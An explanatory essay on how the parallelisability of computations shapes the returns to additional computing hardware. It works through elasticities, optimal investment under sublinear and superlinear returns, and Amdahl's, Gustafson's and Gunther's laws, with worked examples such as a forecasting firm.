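# How parallel computation affects the returns to additional computing capital

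## Computing capital, parallel work and what "returns" means

Parallel computation means using many processors at the same time, on one problem or many. An agent that wants a thousand times more computation has to buy more machines, because it cannot buy a single machine that is a thousand times faster. The value of those machines depends on whether its computations can be divided among them, a question for computer science, and on what it gains from the results, a question closer to economics. Economists use "returns" to mean how output responds when inputs grow.

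Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year from weather forecasts that it runs on 1,000 machines. Another 1,000 machines could add more or less than $10 million a year to that. If the firm's programs cannot keep more than 1,000 machines busy, the new ones may add almost nothing. If customers will pay well only for a level of detail that takes 2,000 machines, the second thousand could add more than the first did. The value of more machines can vary in the same way for a state, an AI system or a whole civilisation, though they may not measure it in dollars.

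### Capital and its value

Computing capital, written K, is the stock of durable hardware that performs computation, together with the power and buildings it needs. A good part of this stock does no computing itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a large AI data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going on computing hardware and $14 billion on everything else, including electrical equipment, buildings and land.

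Adding up such a stock requires a common unit, since chips differ. Epoch AI uses the "H100-equivalent", which converts other chips to Nvidia H100s by their peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the world total tripled during 2025. The unit is rough because a chip's usefulness varies with the job, so two agents with the same measured K may own hardware of rather different value.

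A valuable computation is one that the agent wants to run, or whose result the agent wants, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Nearly all computing today is a means. A 2018 post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, said that "computing power is not something we value deeply for its own sake". People have to find ways of turning it into something they do care about, such as better health, and that is hard. Computation valued for its own sake comes up in speculation about very advanced civilisations. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) consider a civilisation whose goal is happiness and which spends its resources on producing as many happy minds as it can. If those minds are computations, the civilisation wants to run them for their own sake.

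Marginal value, the extra value the agent gains from one more unit of computing capital, can be far below the average value. Cook (2019) recalls a group at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, around 2002, that studied clinical trial methods. The group would need hundreds of hours of processor time for a simulation, then none while it worked out what to do next. After it installed software to harness idle PCs, it sometimes had spare computing power, and nobody could think of a worthwhile use for it. Cook's explanation is that the value of processor time collapses once it is no longer the bottleneck. Between simulations, the bottleneck was the researchers' own thinking. Their thinking was a complementary input, meaning something other than computing capital without which more computing adds little. Demand for computing has changed a great deal since Cook wrote, but a high average value is still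 a poor guide to the value of one more machine.

### Sublinear, linear and superlinear returns

Write V(K) for the value an agent gets from a stock K. The returns exponent, ε, is the percentage by which V rises when K rises by one percent:

ε = (dV/dK) × (K/V)

Economists call this an elasticity. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) uses the same measure for the value a firm gets from spending on AI agents, and relates it to how much the firm should spend. Rearranging the formula shows that marginal value equals ε times average value. The forecasting firm earns an average of $10,000 per machine, so one more machine brings in about $5,000 if ε is 0.5 and about $12,000 if ε is 1.2.

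Returns are sublinear when ε is below 1, linear when it equals 1, and superlinear when it is above 1. If ε is the same at every scale, V is proportional to K^ε, and each doubling of K multiplies V by 2^ε.

| ε | Returns | Value after K doubles | What the firm's second 1,000 machines add per year | Value after K doubles ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | sublinear | × 1.41 | $4.1 million | × 32 |
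| 1 | linear | × 2 | $10 million | × 1,024 |
| 1.2 | superlinear | × 2.30 | $13.0 million | × 4,096 |

When computing capital doubles once, an exponent of 1.2 yields about 15% more than an exponent of 1, a difference that is easy to miss. After ten doublings, it yields four times as much. A stock that tripled every year, as the world's AI hardware did in 2025, would double ten times in a little over six years.

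The same vocabulary is standard in research on cities. According to *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities*, patents, wages and GDP grow superlinearly with a city's population, the length of its streets grows sublinearly, and household water use grows about linearly. The paper equates superlinear growth with what economists call increasing returns. Such an exponent applies to a range of sizes and can change outside it. For example, the forecasting firm's ε might be above 1 until its forecasts are detailed enough to sell, and well below 1 afterwards.

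The returns to capital also depend on what else grows along with K. Economists reserve the phrase "returns to scale" for the case where all inputs grow in the same proportion. Macmillan's *Returns to Scale*, a chapter from a microeconomics textbook, uses a production function in which output is the square root of capital times the square root of labour. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 41%, which corresponds to the sublinear row of the table. The same technology can therefore have constant returns to scale and sublinear returns to capital. An estimate of ε means little unless we know whether labour, data and the other inputs stay fixed or grow too.

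Doubling every input should at least double output, because a car maker, for example, can build an identical factory across the street. Research is an exception. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams may do the same work, and that two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one. This exception matters in practice now because automating research would let an agent turn computing capital into very large numbers of artificial researchers.

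### Work, span and speedup

Whether another machine can speed up a computation depends on which steps have to wait for others. Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, draws a computation as a graph with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to any step that must wait for it. The work is the total number of steps, which is the time one processor would need. The span is the number of steps in the longest chain that must run in sequence, which is the time needed with unlimited processors. Speedup, the time on one processor divided by the time on many, cannot exceed work divided by span, because no schedule can finish in less time than the longest chain takes.

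Suppose a casserole needs sixty potatoes, which take a minute each to cut, and then bakes for forty minutes. The work is 100 minutes. The span is 41 minutes, one for cutting and forty for baking, because the potatoes can all be cut at the same time but baking can't start until they are all cut. Four cooks finish in 55 minutes, a speedup of 1.8. Sixty cooks finish in 41 minutes, a speedup of 2.4, and a sixty-first would save no more time. Teaching material from the University of Washington, which also uses the example of cooks sharing out potatoes, adds that two cooks with only one oven cannot bake at different temperatures at once.

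Sharing work can add a lot to the total effort even when the span is short. Neeman's *Supercomputing in Plain English* gives the example of a thousand-piece jigsaw that one person completes in an hour. Two people might take 35 minutes and four might take 20, while eight would be lucky to finish in 12, five times as fast as one person. Hardly any piece has to be placed before another, so the extra effort comes from people reaching into the same pile and conferring where their parts of the picture meet. The total rises from 60 person-minutes with one person to 70 with two, 80 with four and 96 with eight.

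Neeman's figures are only illustrative, but even slight interference between processors can greatly reduce the performance of real machines. In *Parallel Database Systems*, DeWitt and Gray (1992) calculate that if each new processor slows every other one by 1%, speedup never exceeds 37, and a system of a thousand processors has 4% of the power of a single processor. Switching off most of those processors would increase the system's power, while adding another thousand would reduce it further.

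### Three things more processors can buy

Speedup, as defined above, applies to a fixed job. DeWitt and Gray distinguish it from two kinds of "scaleup", in which the job grows with the hardware. Each of the three cases corresponds to a different purchase.

An agent can use additional computing capital to get the same answer sooner, which engineers often call strong scaling. The forecasting firm would have its existing forecast ready at four in the morning instead of six. In the ideal case, a system four times larger does a one-hour job in fifteen minutes. Span limits how much faster the job can run, and extra speed adds little value if the forecast is already ready before customers wake up.

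An agent can also use additional computing capital to solve a larger problem in the same time. For example, the firm could divide the atmosphere into a finer grid, or simulate two weeks instead of one. DeWitt and Gray call this batch scaleup. Larger problems often contain more steps that can run in parallel. Westrick gives the example of adding up a list of numbers by repeatedly splitting it in half. The work grows in proportion to the length of the list, but the span grows only with the logarithm of that length. A million numbers take about a million additions, but the longest chain of additions that must be done one after another is only about twenty steps. However, the value of the answer tends to grow more slowly than the size of the problem, since a grid with twice as many cells seldom gives a forecast worth twice as much.

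Finally, the firm could buy more separate answers, keeping its forecast as it is and running others for new regions and new customers. Each request is a small independent job that can run on its own processor, which is why DeWitt and Gray consider this kind of scaleup, transaction scaleup, ideally suited to parallel systems. Course notes from the University of Washington (2014) classify both kinds of scaleup as weak scaling, where the problem size per processor stays fixed. With separate answers, the hardware may deliver close to linear returns in answers per hour. Whether their value grows as fast depends on whether anyone wants the additional answers and whether they differ from the ones the firm already has.

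This distinction matters for the rest of the subject because the same 1,000 machines might be nearly worthless to the firm for getting its forecast earlier, but worth the full $10 million a year for serving customers in another country. A figure for "the returns to computing" is hard to apply unless readers know what the machines are used for.

Trammell describes what it would take to raise a robot factory's productivity. Engineers would have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds, so no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. More engineers can try more ideas in each round, but the rounds still come one after another.

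The returns also depend on what an agent values. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation spread across a supercluster of galaxies, which a message takes 326 million years to cross. If the civilisation wants happiness in many separate places, each place can compute without waiting for the others. If it has to bring its whole state up to date before taking the next step, it must wait for the messages, even with identical hardware.

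### The steps of an estimate

An estimate of how much an agent would invest in computing capital goes through six steps, in this order:

1. Find the rule that links returns to investment, so that a value of ε and a price for machines together give an amount the agent would buy. This comes first because it shows how precisely the estimate needs to pin down ε.
2. Work out how far the agent's computations can be split. Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law, which give the speedup for a fixed problem and for a growing one, belong here.
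3. Put a value on the results, separately for answers that come sooner, answers to larger problems and additional answers.
4. Measure what can be measured. Where someone has given the same task to different amounts of hardware, or to teams of AI agents of different sizes, the results can replace assumptions from the two steps before.
5. Identify the other inputs, such as data, experiments and labour, and ask whether they will grow as fast as K. If they will not, an exponent from a period when they did is too high.
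6. Check the answer, by varying ε across its plausible range and by comparing the predicted investment with what agents of that kind actually spend.

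## How the shape of returns sets the amount invested

Suppose that every machine costs the same amount, c, and that the value of the whole stock is V = A·K^ε, where A is the value of a single machine on its own. V and c have to cover the same period, so a firm that counts its earnings by the year should use the yearly cost of a machine, which includes a year's share of the purchase price and the year's interest, power and floor space.

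### The buyer's optimum

The buyer wants the largest possible gap between value and cost, A·K^ε − cK. One more machine adds εA·K^(ε−1) to value and c to cost. If ε is below 1, the added value shrinks as K grows, so the buyer should continue until the two amounts are equal:

εA·K^(ε−1) = c

Solving for K gives the best stock:

K* = (εA/c)^(1/(1−ε))

If the forecasting firm has an ε of 0.5, the last of its 1,000 machines adds about $5,000 a year, so 1,000 is the right number when a machine costs $5,000 a year. At a lower price the firm should buy more machines, and at a higher price it should keep fewer.

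Multiplying both sides of the condition by K gives εV = cK, where cK is the firm's total spending. At the optimum, then, spending divided by value equals ε. Cunningham derives this condition for a firm deciding how much to spend on AI agents. The forecasting firm spends $5 million to get $10 million in value, a share of 0.5, and keeps the rest. The derivation uses only the slope of the value curve at the chosen point, so it also holds for curves that are not power laws.

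Spending can therefore be small even when the value it produces is large. An agent with an exponent ε of 0.1 gets $10 of value for each dollar it spends, while one with an ε of 0.5 gets $2. If a company spent equal amounts on AI agents with an ε of 0.1 and staff with an ε of 0.5, the AI agents would account for five times as much value as the staff. Cunningham concludes that shares of spending are poor predictors of what AI agents are worth.

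With several inputs, economists can use a related result to turn spending into an estimate of returns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the growth of research effort at AI companies by averaging the growth rates of staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. This method works if the company picks the cheapest mix of inputs and if doubling all of them doubles research effort. It would be misleading for a company that bought chips early to keep them from a rival.

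### How much a change in price matters

Halving the price multiplies K* by 2^(1/(1−ε)), which grows very quickly as ε approaches 1.

| ε | Best stock after the price halves | Total spending after the price halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 2.2 | × 1.1 |
| 0.5 | × 4 | × 2 |
| 0.75 | × 16 | × 8 |
| 0.9 | × 1,024 | × 512 |
| 0.95 | × about 1 million | × about 520,000 |

When c halves, the buyer has to add machines until their marginal value has also halved. That takes four times as many machines if ε is 0.5 and about a thousand times as many if ε is 0.9. Doubling A has the same effect on K* as halving c, so a firm that overestimates what its customers will pay by a factor of two will buy too many machines by the same multiple.

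A mistake about ε itself can be worse. Suppose the forecasting firm knows what its 1,000 machines earn but is unsure of ε, and the price drops to $2,500 a year. The firm should own 4,000 machines if ε is 0.5, about 336,000 if ε is 0.8, and about 366 million if ε is 0.9. No forecasting firm will ever need 366 million machines, which suggests that an exponent of 0.9 could not hold over such a range.

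The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. For this buyer it equals 1/(1−ε), which is above 1 for every ε between 0 and 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrencies that pay people for useful computation, proves that total spending rises as the price falls whenever this elasticity is above 1. The paper predicts that demand for running AI models will behave this way. This pattern is called the Jevons effect, after the economist who noticed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

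Measured elasticities are lower than that prediction might suggest. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects three estimates for rented cloud computers. The oldest, for Amazon's service in 2013, is 1.2. A recent one ranges from 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of machines, and another is about 0.5. For language models, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above one.

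Taken at face value, an elasticity of 1.2 implies an ε of only 0.17, and an elasticity just above 1 implies an ε close to zero. Elasticities below 1 don't fit the formula. Customers may need longer than these studies allow to rewrite their software and find new uses for cheap computing, in which case the long-run elasticities would be higher. ε may also vary.

### Returns near the chosen scale

The forecasting firm might have too few potential customers to ever earn more than $20 million a year. Its value curve could then be V = $20 million × K/(K + 1,000). With 1,000 machines, the firm earns $10 million and has an ε of 0.5, as before. But when the price of a machine falls from $5,000 to $2,500, the firm should expand to only 1,828 machines, less than half of the 4,000 that the power law gives. At that size, its ε is 0.35, and its spending has fallen from $5 million to $4.6 million. A flattening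 curve can therefore produce the low elasticities in the cloud studies.

Let s be the percentage by which ε changes when K rises by one percent. The price elasticity is then 1/(1 − ε − s). When ε is constant, s is zero and this reduces to the earlier formula. When ε falls as the stock grows, s is negative and the buyer responds less to price.

Cunningham and colleagues also avoid assuming constant elasticities in their models of AI research. Some improvements have an upper limit. For example, if software already achieves half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance, further research can at most double its efficiency.

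The buyer needs to know ε near the stock it will choose, but it does not know that stock in advance. It can find the right stock by trial and error, comparing ε with the ratio of spending to value at each stock it considers. At the price of $2,500, the firm with the flattening curve has an ε of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.25 at 1,000 machines, so another machine is worth more than it costs. At 4,000 machines, ε is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.63, so the last machine is worth less than it costs. The two are equal at 1,828 machines, so the firm buys that many.

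This search relies on marginal value falling all the way along the curve. With linear or superlinear returns it doesn't.

### When returns are linear or superlinear

The exponent in the formula for K*, 1/(1−ε), is undefined when ε equals 1. *Production of a Single Good* (2023), a chapter of microeconomics notes, works through this case, in which returns are linear. Each of the forecasting firm's machines then adds $10,000 a year, however many it has. The firm should buy every machine it can get if each costs $9,900, and none if each costs $10,100. At exactly $10,000, any number is equally good.

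With superlinear returns the equation has a solution again, but the firm loses the most by investing that amount. Suppose ε is 1.2 and a machine costs $15,000 a year. Marginal value then equals the price at 3,052 machines. Losses grow up to that point because each machine adds less value than it costs, then shrink because each further machine adds more than it costs.

| Machines | Average value per machine | Value minus cost, per year |
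|---|---|---|
| 500 | $8,706 | −$3.1 million |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | −$5.0 million |
| 3,052 | $12,500 | −$7.6 million |
| 7,594 | $15,000 | 0 |
| 20,000 | $18,206 | +$64 million |

The spending condition still holds at 3,052 machines, where the firm spends 1.2 times what it earns. A firm should buy nothing unless it can reach the break-even size of 7,594, and if it can, it should keep expanding. Expanding cautiously works badly because a firm that tried 500 machines and then 500 more would see its losses grow and would probably give up, even though it would have made a large profit by buying 20,000. But a firm that already owned 3,052 machines and could not resell them should expand at once, since every further machine would earn more than it cost.

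According to *Production of a Single Good*, a firm with persistent increasing returns cannot take market prices as given. If it set its own prices, it might have to lower them to sell more, and its profit could then have a maximum. In the notation used here, V already includes the lower selling price, so the effect appears as a lower ε.

Many curves are superlinear only at the beginning. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) includes estimates for computer vision systems. For a task with 1,000 classes, the elasticities of data, computing and model size add up to more than 1 at a small scale and less than 1 at a medium scale. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord reads a similar pattern from charts of what AI agents achieve at different costs. The elasticity starts above 1, falls to 1 at what Ord calls the sweet spot, and later drops to 0.1.

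Diminishing marginal returns set in before the sweet spot, although Ord treats the two as the same point. At the sweet spot the elasticity is 1, so marginal and average returns are equal, which happens where the average peaks. On a curve that first steepens and then flattens, marginal returns are already falling by that point.

A buyer facing a fixed price never does best by stopping on the superlinear part of such a curve. For stopping there to be best, its spending ratio would have to equal ε, which is above 1 on that part, so the buyer would lose money. The superlinear part determines how large a purchase must be to break even, and the later, flatter part determines how much more the buyer should purchase beyond that point.

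### What stops a buyer with superlinear returns

If the value curve stays superlinear, something else must limit how many machines a buyer purchases. Rising prices could do so, since a large enough buyer drives up the price of its own machines. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), an economic model of AI and employment, assumes that the quantity of computing supplied rises by η percent when its price rises by one percent. Total spending on K machines is then proportional to K^(1+1/η).

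The buyer has a finite optimum if this cost eventually grows faster than value, which requires ε to be below 1 + 1/η. If η is 2, spending grows as K^1.5, so a buyer with an ε of 1.2 stops expanding at some point. Its spending ratio at the optimum is ε divided by 1 + 1/η, or 80%. If η is 10, spending grows only as K^1.1, and the same buyer would keep expanding.

Prices for some components are climbing. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports forecasts from the market research firm TrendForce that memory chips will take 47% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It attributes this to sharply rising contract prices as well as growing purchases.

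A limited budget can also stop a company from buying more computing capital. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's forecast that nine large cloud companies will invest $957 billion in capital in 2026, about twice as much as the year before, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. This spending leaves little operating cash to spare, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). Once a company has spent the cash from its operations, it has to draw on savings or raise money from lenders or shareholders to invest more.

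This boom is compatible with sublinear returns. A company with an ε of 0.5 quadruples its spending if A doubles at a constant price. A rises whenever better software or new customers make each machine more valuable.

Budgets also make price elasticities harder to interpret. An agent that always spends its whole budget buys twice as many machines when the price halves, so its price elasticity is exactly 1, whatever its ε. The estimates of Demirer and colleagues, just above 1, could therefore come from customers with fixed budgets, in which case they would be weak evidence about the value those customers get from more computing.

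A shortage of another input can make investment fall even as hardware improves. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a company that trains a language model and sells its output. The model's quality depends on its size and the amount of training data, and increasing only one brings no improvement.

As long as data is plentiful, cheaper computation leads the company to train larger models on more data, and in most versions of the theory the company spends more on training. If data runs out, the amount of data determines the best model size, so hardware that does twice as much computation per dollar halves the company's training bill. Twice as much data would raise the bill about fourfold, because the company would train a model about twice as large on all of it.

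Hao and Merrill also compare their theory with actual growth in training computation, which is about fivefold a year. When data is plentiful, the upper limit on profitable growth depends on how quickly customers lose interest in further quality improvements. The limit is 4.1-fold a year under their default assumption and 7.6-fold if demand rises linearly with quality. After five years, the higher limit allows more than twenty times as much spending as the lower.

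They conclude that actual growth is too fast under the default assumption. However, their limits apply to growth in dollars, while the fivefold figure is growth in computation. They assume that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year, so a limit of 4.1-fold in dollars is about 5.6-fold in computation, which is above the actual fivefold growth.

### Dividing a fixed endowment

The buyer so far has paid for machines with money that keeps its worth however much of it goes on computing. A state or a civilisation may instead have a fixed endowment R of labour, energy or materials, and whatever it puts into computing is no longer available for producing other things. Suppose it uses its computers to design better factories. More computing makes each factory more productive but leaves fewer resources for building factories. A simple way to write the total value is

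K^ε × (R − K)

Moving a little more of the endowment into computing raises the first factor and lowers the second. The best split is where the percentage gain equals the percentage loss, which means ε/K = 1/(R − K). Rearranging gives the share that goes to computing:

K/R = ε/(1 + ε)

| ε | Share of the endowment in computing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 47% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 52% |
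| 3 | 75% |

The share an agent invests in computing does not change abruptly at ε = 1. Even with strongly superlinear returns, the agent keeps part of its endowment out of computing, because the best factory designs are worthless without factories. Misjudging ε also loses little value. For example, an agent that believed ε was 0.5 when it was 1 would put a third of its endowment into computing instead of the optimal half, and would still get 89% of the highest possible value.

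AI companies face a version of this choice when they divide their computing between training a model and running it for users. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* covers the case where a company can keep the same performance by training more and computing less for each answer. If using 10 times as much computing for training lets the company divide the computing per answer by 10^α, the best share for training is α/(1 + α), the same formula with α in place of ε.

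If α is 2, a company that uses 150 units of computation for training and 150 for running could raise training by 26%, cut running by 37%, and get the same performance from 283 units in total. If it started from 200 units for training and 100 for running, the same change would raise the total to 315, and no other change that kept performance the same would lower it. One activity would need ten times as much computation as the other only if α were 10 or 0.1. Epoch AI finds no support for values so far from 1, and therefore expects companies to use comparable amounts of computation for the two. As with the buyer, this result depends on the exponent only near the company's actual choice.

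The moderate shares in the table depend on the assumption that the values of computing and production multiply. If they were added instead, each unit of endowment put into a machine would reduce production by one unit, and the agent would face the same problem as the buyer with a fixed price and a limited budget. With an ε above 1, the agent would then do best by putting either everything or nothing into computing. Whether the values multiply or add depends on what the agent wants the machines for. Computers that design factories make the rest of the endowment more productive, so their value multiplies that of production, but computers that run happy minds may be valuable even without any factories.

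Because the factors multiply, total value under the best split is proportional to R^(1+ε), so doubling the endowment R more than doubles value for any positive ε. Epoch AI applies this reasoning to the chips a company uses to train an AI model once and then run many copies of it. With twice as many chips, the company can run twice as many copies and also train a better model for all of them. If the exponent for training is about 1, which Epoch AI considers plausible but very uncertain, doubling the chips would produce four times the output, as long as prices stayed the same.

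Such a company could be putting only half of its chips into training and still face superlinear returns to its whole stock. If it could buy more chips at a fixed price, then, like the forecasting firm with an ε above 1, it would always want more once it was past break-even. Epoch AI expects such returns to last for only a limited number of doublings. Each unit of output needs some minimum amount of computation, and a model already close to that minimum gains little from further training.

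## Measuring how far a computation can be split

To estimate ε near a planned stock, a buyer has to know how much faster its programs run on more processors. Suppose the forecasting firm's program takes 100 minutes on one processor. It spends 5 of those minutes reading in the day's observations and writing out the forecast, work that can't be split among processors. The other 95 minutes are calculations that any number of processors can share equally.

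### A fixed job and a growing job

On p processors, the program takes 5 + 95/p minutes. If s is the serial share, here 5%, the speedup is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. With 100 processors the forecast takes 5.95 minutes, a speedup of 16.8. It always takes at least 5 minutes, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/s, or 20.

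In 1988 John Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories, pointed out that people with bigger machines usually run bigger jobs. Suppose the firm owns 100 processors and has 100 minutes each night. It makes its grid finer until the job fills the time, with 5 minutes of serial work and 95 minutes in which every processor is busy. A single processor would need 5 + 95 × 100 = 9,505 minutes for this larger job, so the speedup is 95. The general formula, Gustafson's law, is

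s + (1 − s)p

It has no ceiling. Gustafson reported speedups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors.

The two laws are consistent because s means something different in each. In Amdahl's law it is the serial share of the running time on one processor, and in Gustafson's it is the serial share of the running time on the whole machine. The firm's larger job has a serial share of 5% on 100 processors, but only about 0.05% on one. Putting 0.05% into Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 95 again.

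If a forecast's value were proportional to the speedup, ε for the fixed job would be (1 − s)/(1 − s + sp).

| Processors | Speedup, fixed job | ε, fixed job | Speedup, growing job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.66 | 9.6 |
| 19 | 10 | 0.50 | 18 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 0.16 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 950 |

For the growing job, ε stays above 0.99 throughout. A buyer who picks the wrong law could therefore misjudge ε by a factor of six at 100 processors and fifty at 1,000.

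Amdahl's law applies when the agent wants the same answer sooner, and Gustafson's when it wants to solve a larger problem in the same time, provided the serial part doesn't grow with the problem. In weather forecasting the serial part does grow, because a forecast advances through time steps one after another and a finer grid needs shorter steps. Halving the grid spacing in all three directions produces eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, which is 16 times the work. With 16 times as many processors, each one handles half as many cells for twice as many steps. If the grid and the number of processors keep growing this way, there are eventually more processors than cells.

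### Estimating the parallel share

Even expert programmers rarely know what share of a program can run in parallel, but they can infer it from a test. If the program runs S times faster on p processors, Amdahl's law implies a parallel share of

F = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/p)

A program that runs 10 times faster on 19 processors than on one has a parallel share, F, of 0.95. In *Amdahl’s Law in the Datacenter Era*, Zahedi, Llull and Lee applied this formula to 22 programs for tasks such as data analysis, finance and video processing, run on servers with 24 cores. F ranged from 0.55 to 0.99, so the maximum speedup ranged from about 2 to 100 times.

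If Amdahl's law describes a program well, tests with different numbers of processors should all give the same F. They did for most of the programs, but for some, F fell as the number of processors rose. These included a program whose small dataset provided only 11 tasks, and programs that analyse networks, such as one that ranks web pages by their links. F fell for the network programs because the parts of a network exchange more messages when more processors share them. A buyer whose own tests show F falling can expect a large machine to do worse than Amdahl's law predicts.

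A steady F is still risky to extrapolate when it is close to 1. On ten processors, a program with an F of 0.99 has a speedup of 9.2, and one with 0.98 has a speedup of 8.5. That 8% difference would be easy to miss in a noisy test, but the ceiling on speedup is 100 for the first program and 50 for the second.

### Bounds from work and span

Amdahl's law divides a program into a part that nobody can split and a part that splits without limit. Work and span can describe any pattern of steps that wait for other steps. Since p processors complete at most p steps at once, and no schedule can beat the longest chain,

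time on p processors ≥ max(work/p, span)

If no processor is ever idle while a step is ready to run, the job takes at most work/p + span, which is at most twice the lower bound. At any moment, either all the processors are busy or every ready step is already running. All the processors can be busy for at most work/p in total. While every ready step is running, the longest remaining chain gets shorter, which can last for at most the span.

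For the casserole with four cooks, the bounds are 41 and 66 minutes, and the actual time was 55.

Work divided by span is roughly the number of processors a job can use. Summing a million numbers takes about a million steps of work and has a span of about 20, so it can use about 50,000 processors. With 1,000 processors, the sum takes between 1,000 and 1,020 steps, which is almost a perfect speedup.

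The span depends on the algorithm as well as the problem. If a program adds the same numbers by keeping a running total, each addition needs the previous result, so the span is a million and extra processors don't make the program faster. An agent whose program has stopped getting faster may need a different algorithm more than different hardware.

### Problems that may be inherently serial

For some problems, there may be no algorithm with a short span. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NC is the class of problems that many processors can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of that size. The number of processors may grow as a power of the size. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so an NC algorithm might take 20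 or 400 steps.

Every problem in NC is also in P. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, and the main candidates are the P-complete problems. One is to compute the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its inputs. Each gate's output depends on the gates that feed it, and nobody knows a general way to avoid evaluating those gates first. A fast parallel method can translate any problem in P into this one, so if this one were in NC, all of P would be.

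Nobody appears to have proved that NC and P differ, even after AI systems settled many other questions in the field during 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, contains 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of them resolves the question. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, differ. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. The obstacle is similar to the one Fortnow describes for P versus NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which is that a proof has to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

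Algebraic circuits, which use only addition and multiplication, provide some evidence on the other side. Theorists can rearrange any efficient circuit for a problem in VP so that its longest chain of operations grows only as the square of a logarithm, which means that no efficient computation in this restricted setting is inherently serial. However, Fortnow warns that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones.

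Researchers also continue to find parallel algorithms for old problems. One such problem is to pair everyone in one group with a willing partner in another. As Aaronson reports in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026), five researchers posted a proof in June that this problem belongs to NC, settling a question open since the 1980s. Fast parallel algorithms that rely on random choices already existed, so the problem was never a leading candidate for being inherently sequential.

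*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI. It hypothesizes that progress in reasoning, decision making and predicting how systems change over time requires more steps in sequence, not only more parallel computation. The paper assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, and gives reasons to think that many practical problems are among them. For example, a row of cells that follows eight simple rules can imitate any computer, as can a set of colliding billiard balls, so a general shortcut for predicting either would be a shortcut for all computation.

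They also cite experiments in which language models scored higher on four mathematics benchmarks when they used a fixed budget of text on one long chain of reasoning than when they split it among many short attempts and took a majority vote. In another experiment, a neural network with eight layers controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with four layers that were each 16 times wider. These results suggest that performance on those tasks was limited more by the number of sequential steps than by the amount of parallel computation. They don't prove that the tasks are inherently serial, since voting is only one way to use many attempts.

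Liu and colleagues note that their argument concerns the hardest cases of a problem. A parallel algorithm may still handle most cases that come up in practice, or give an accurate enough answer.

"Inherently serial" also describes how time grows with the size of the problem, and an inherently serial problem may still have plenty of work to divide among processors. For example, simulating a million cells for a million time steps has a work of a trillion steps and a span of about a million, so it can use around a million processors. An agent with a thousand processors would see nearly linear returns.

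Beyond that point, the agent could try to replace sequential steps with guesses. If each step has two possible outcomes, about a million processors could follow all the possible paths through the next 20 steps at once and keep the right one. Skipping 40 steps would take about a trillion processors. Liu and colleagues mention a similar trade-off, in which the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of steps. The speedup from guessing grows so slowly that ε is close to zero.

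### When communication slows the job

The formulas so far allow extra processors to be useless but never harmful. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added a term for the effort of keeping processors consistent with one another. Gunther's law gives a speedup of

p / (1 + σ(p − 1) + κp(p − 1))

The σ term represents waiting for something that only one processor can use at a time. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with σ as the serial share. The κ term represents exchanges between pairs of processors, and it grows roughly with the square of p because the number of pairs does. Speedup peaks when p equals the square root of (1 − σ)/κ and falls after that.

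Suppose σ is 5% and κ is one in ten thousand. The peak comes at about 97 processors.

| Processors | Speedup under Amdahl's law | Speedup under Gunther's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.90 | 6.85 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 |

The two laws would be hard to tell apart in a test on ten processors, but on ten thousand the job would run more slowly than on a single processor. An agent that knows this can avoid the loss by dividing its processors among separate jobs, if it has enough of them. With 1,000 processors, for example, it can run ten jobs on 100 processors each and do 144 times as much work as one processor would.

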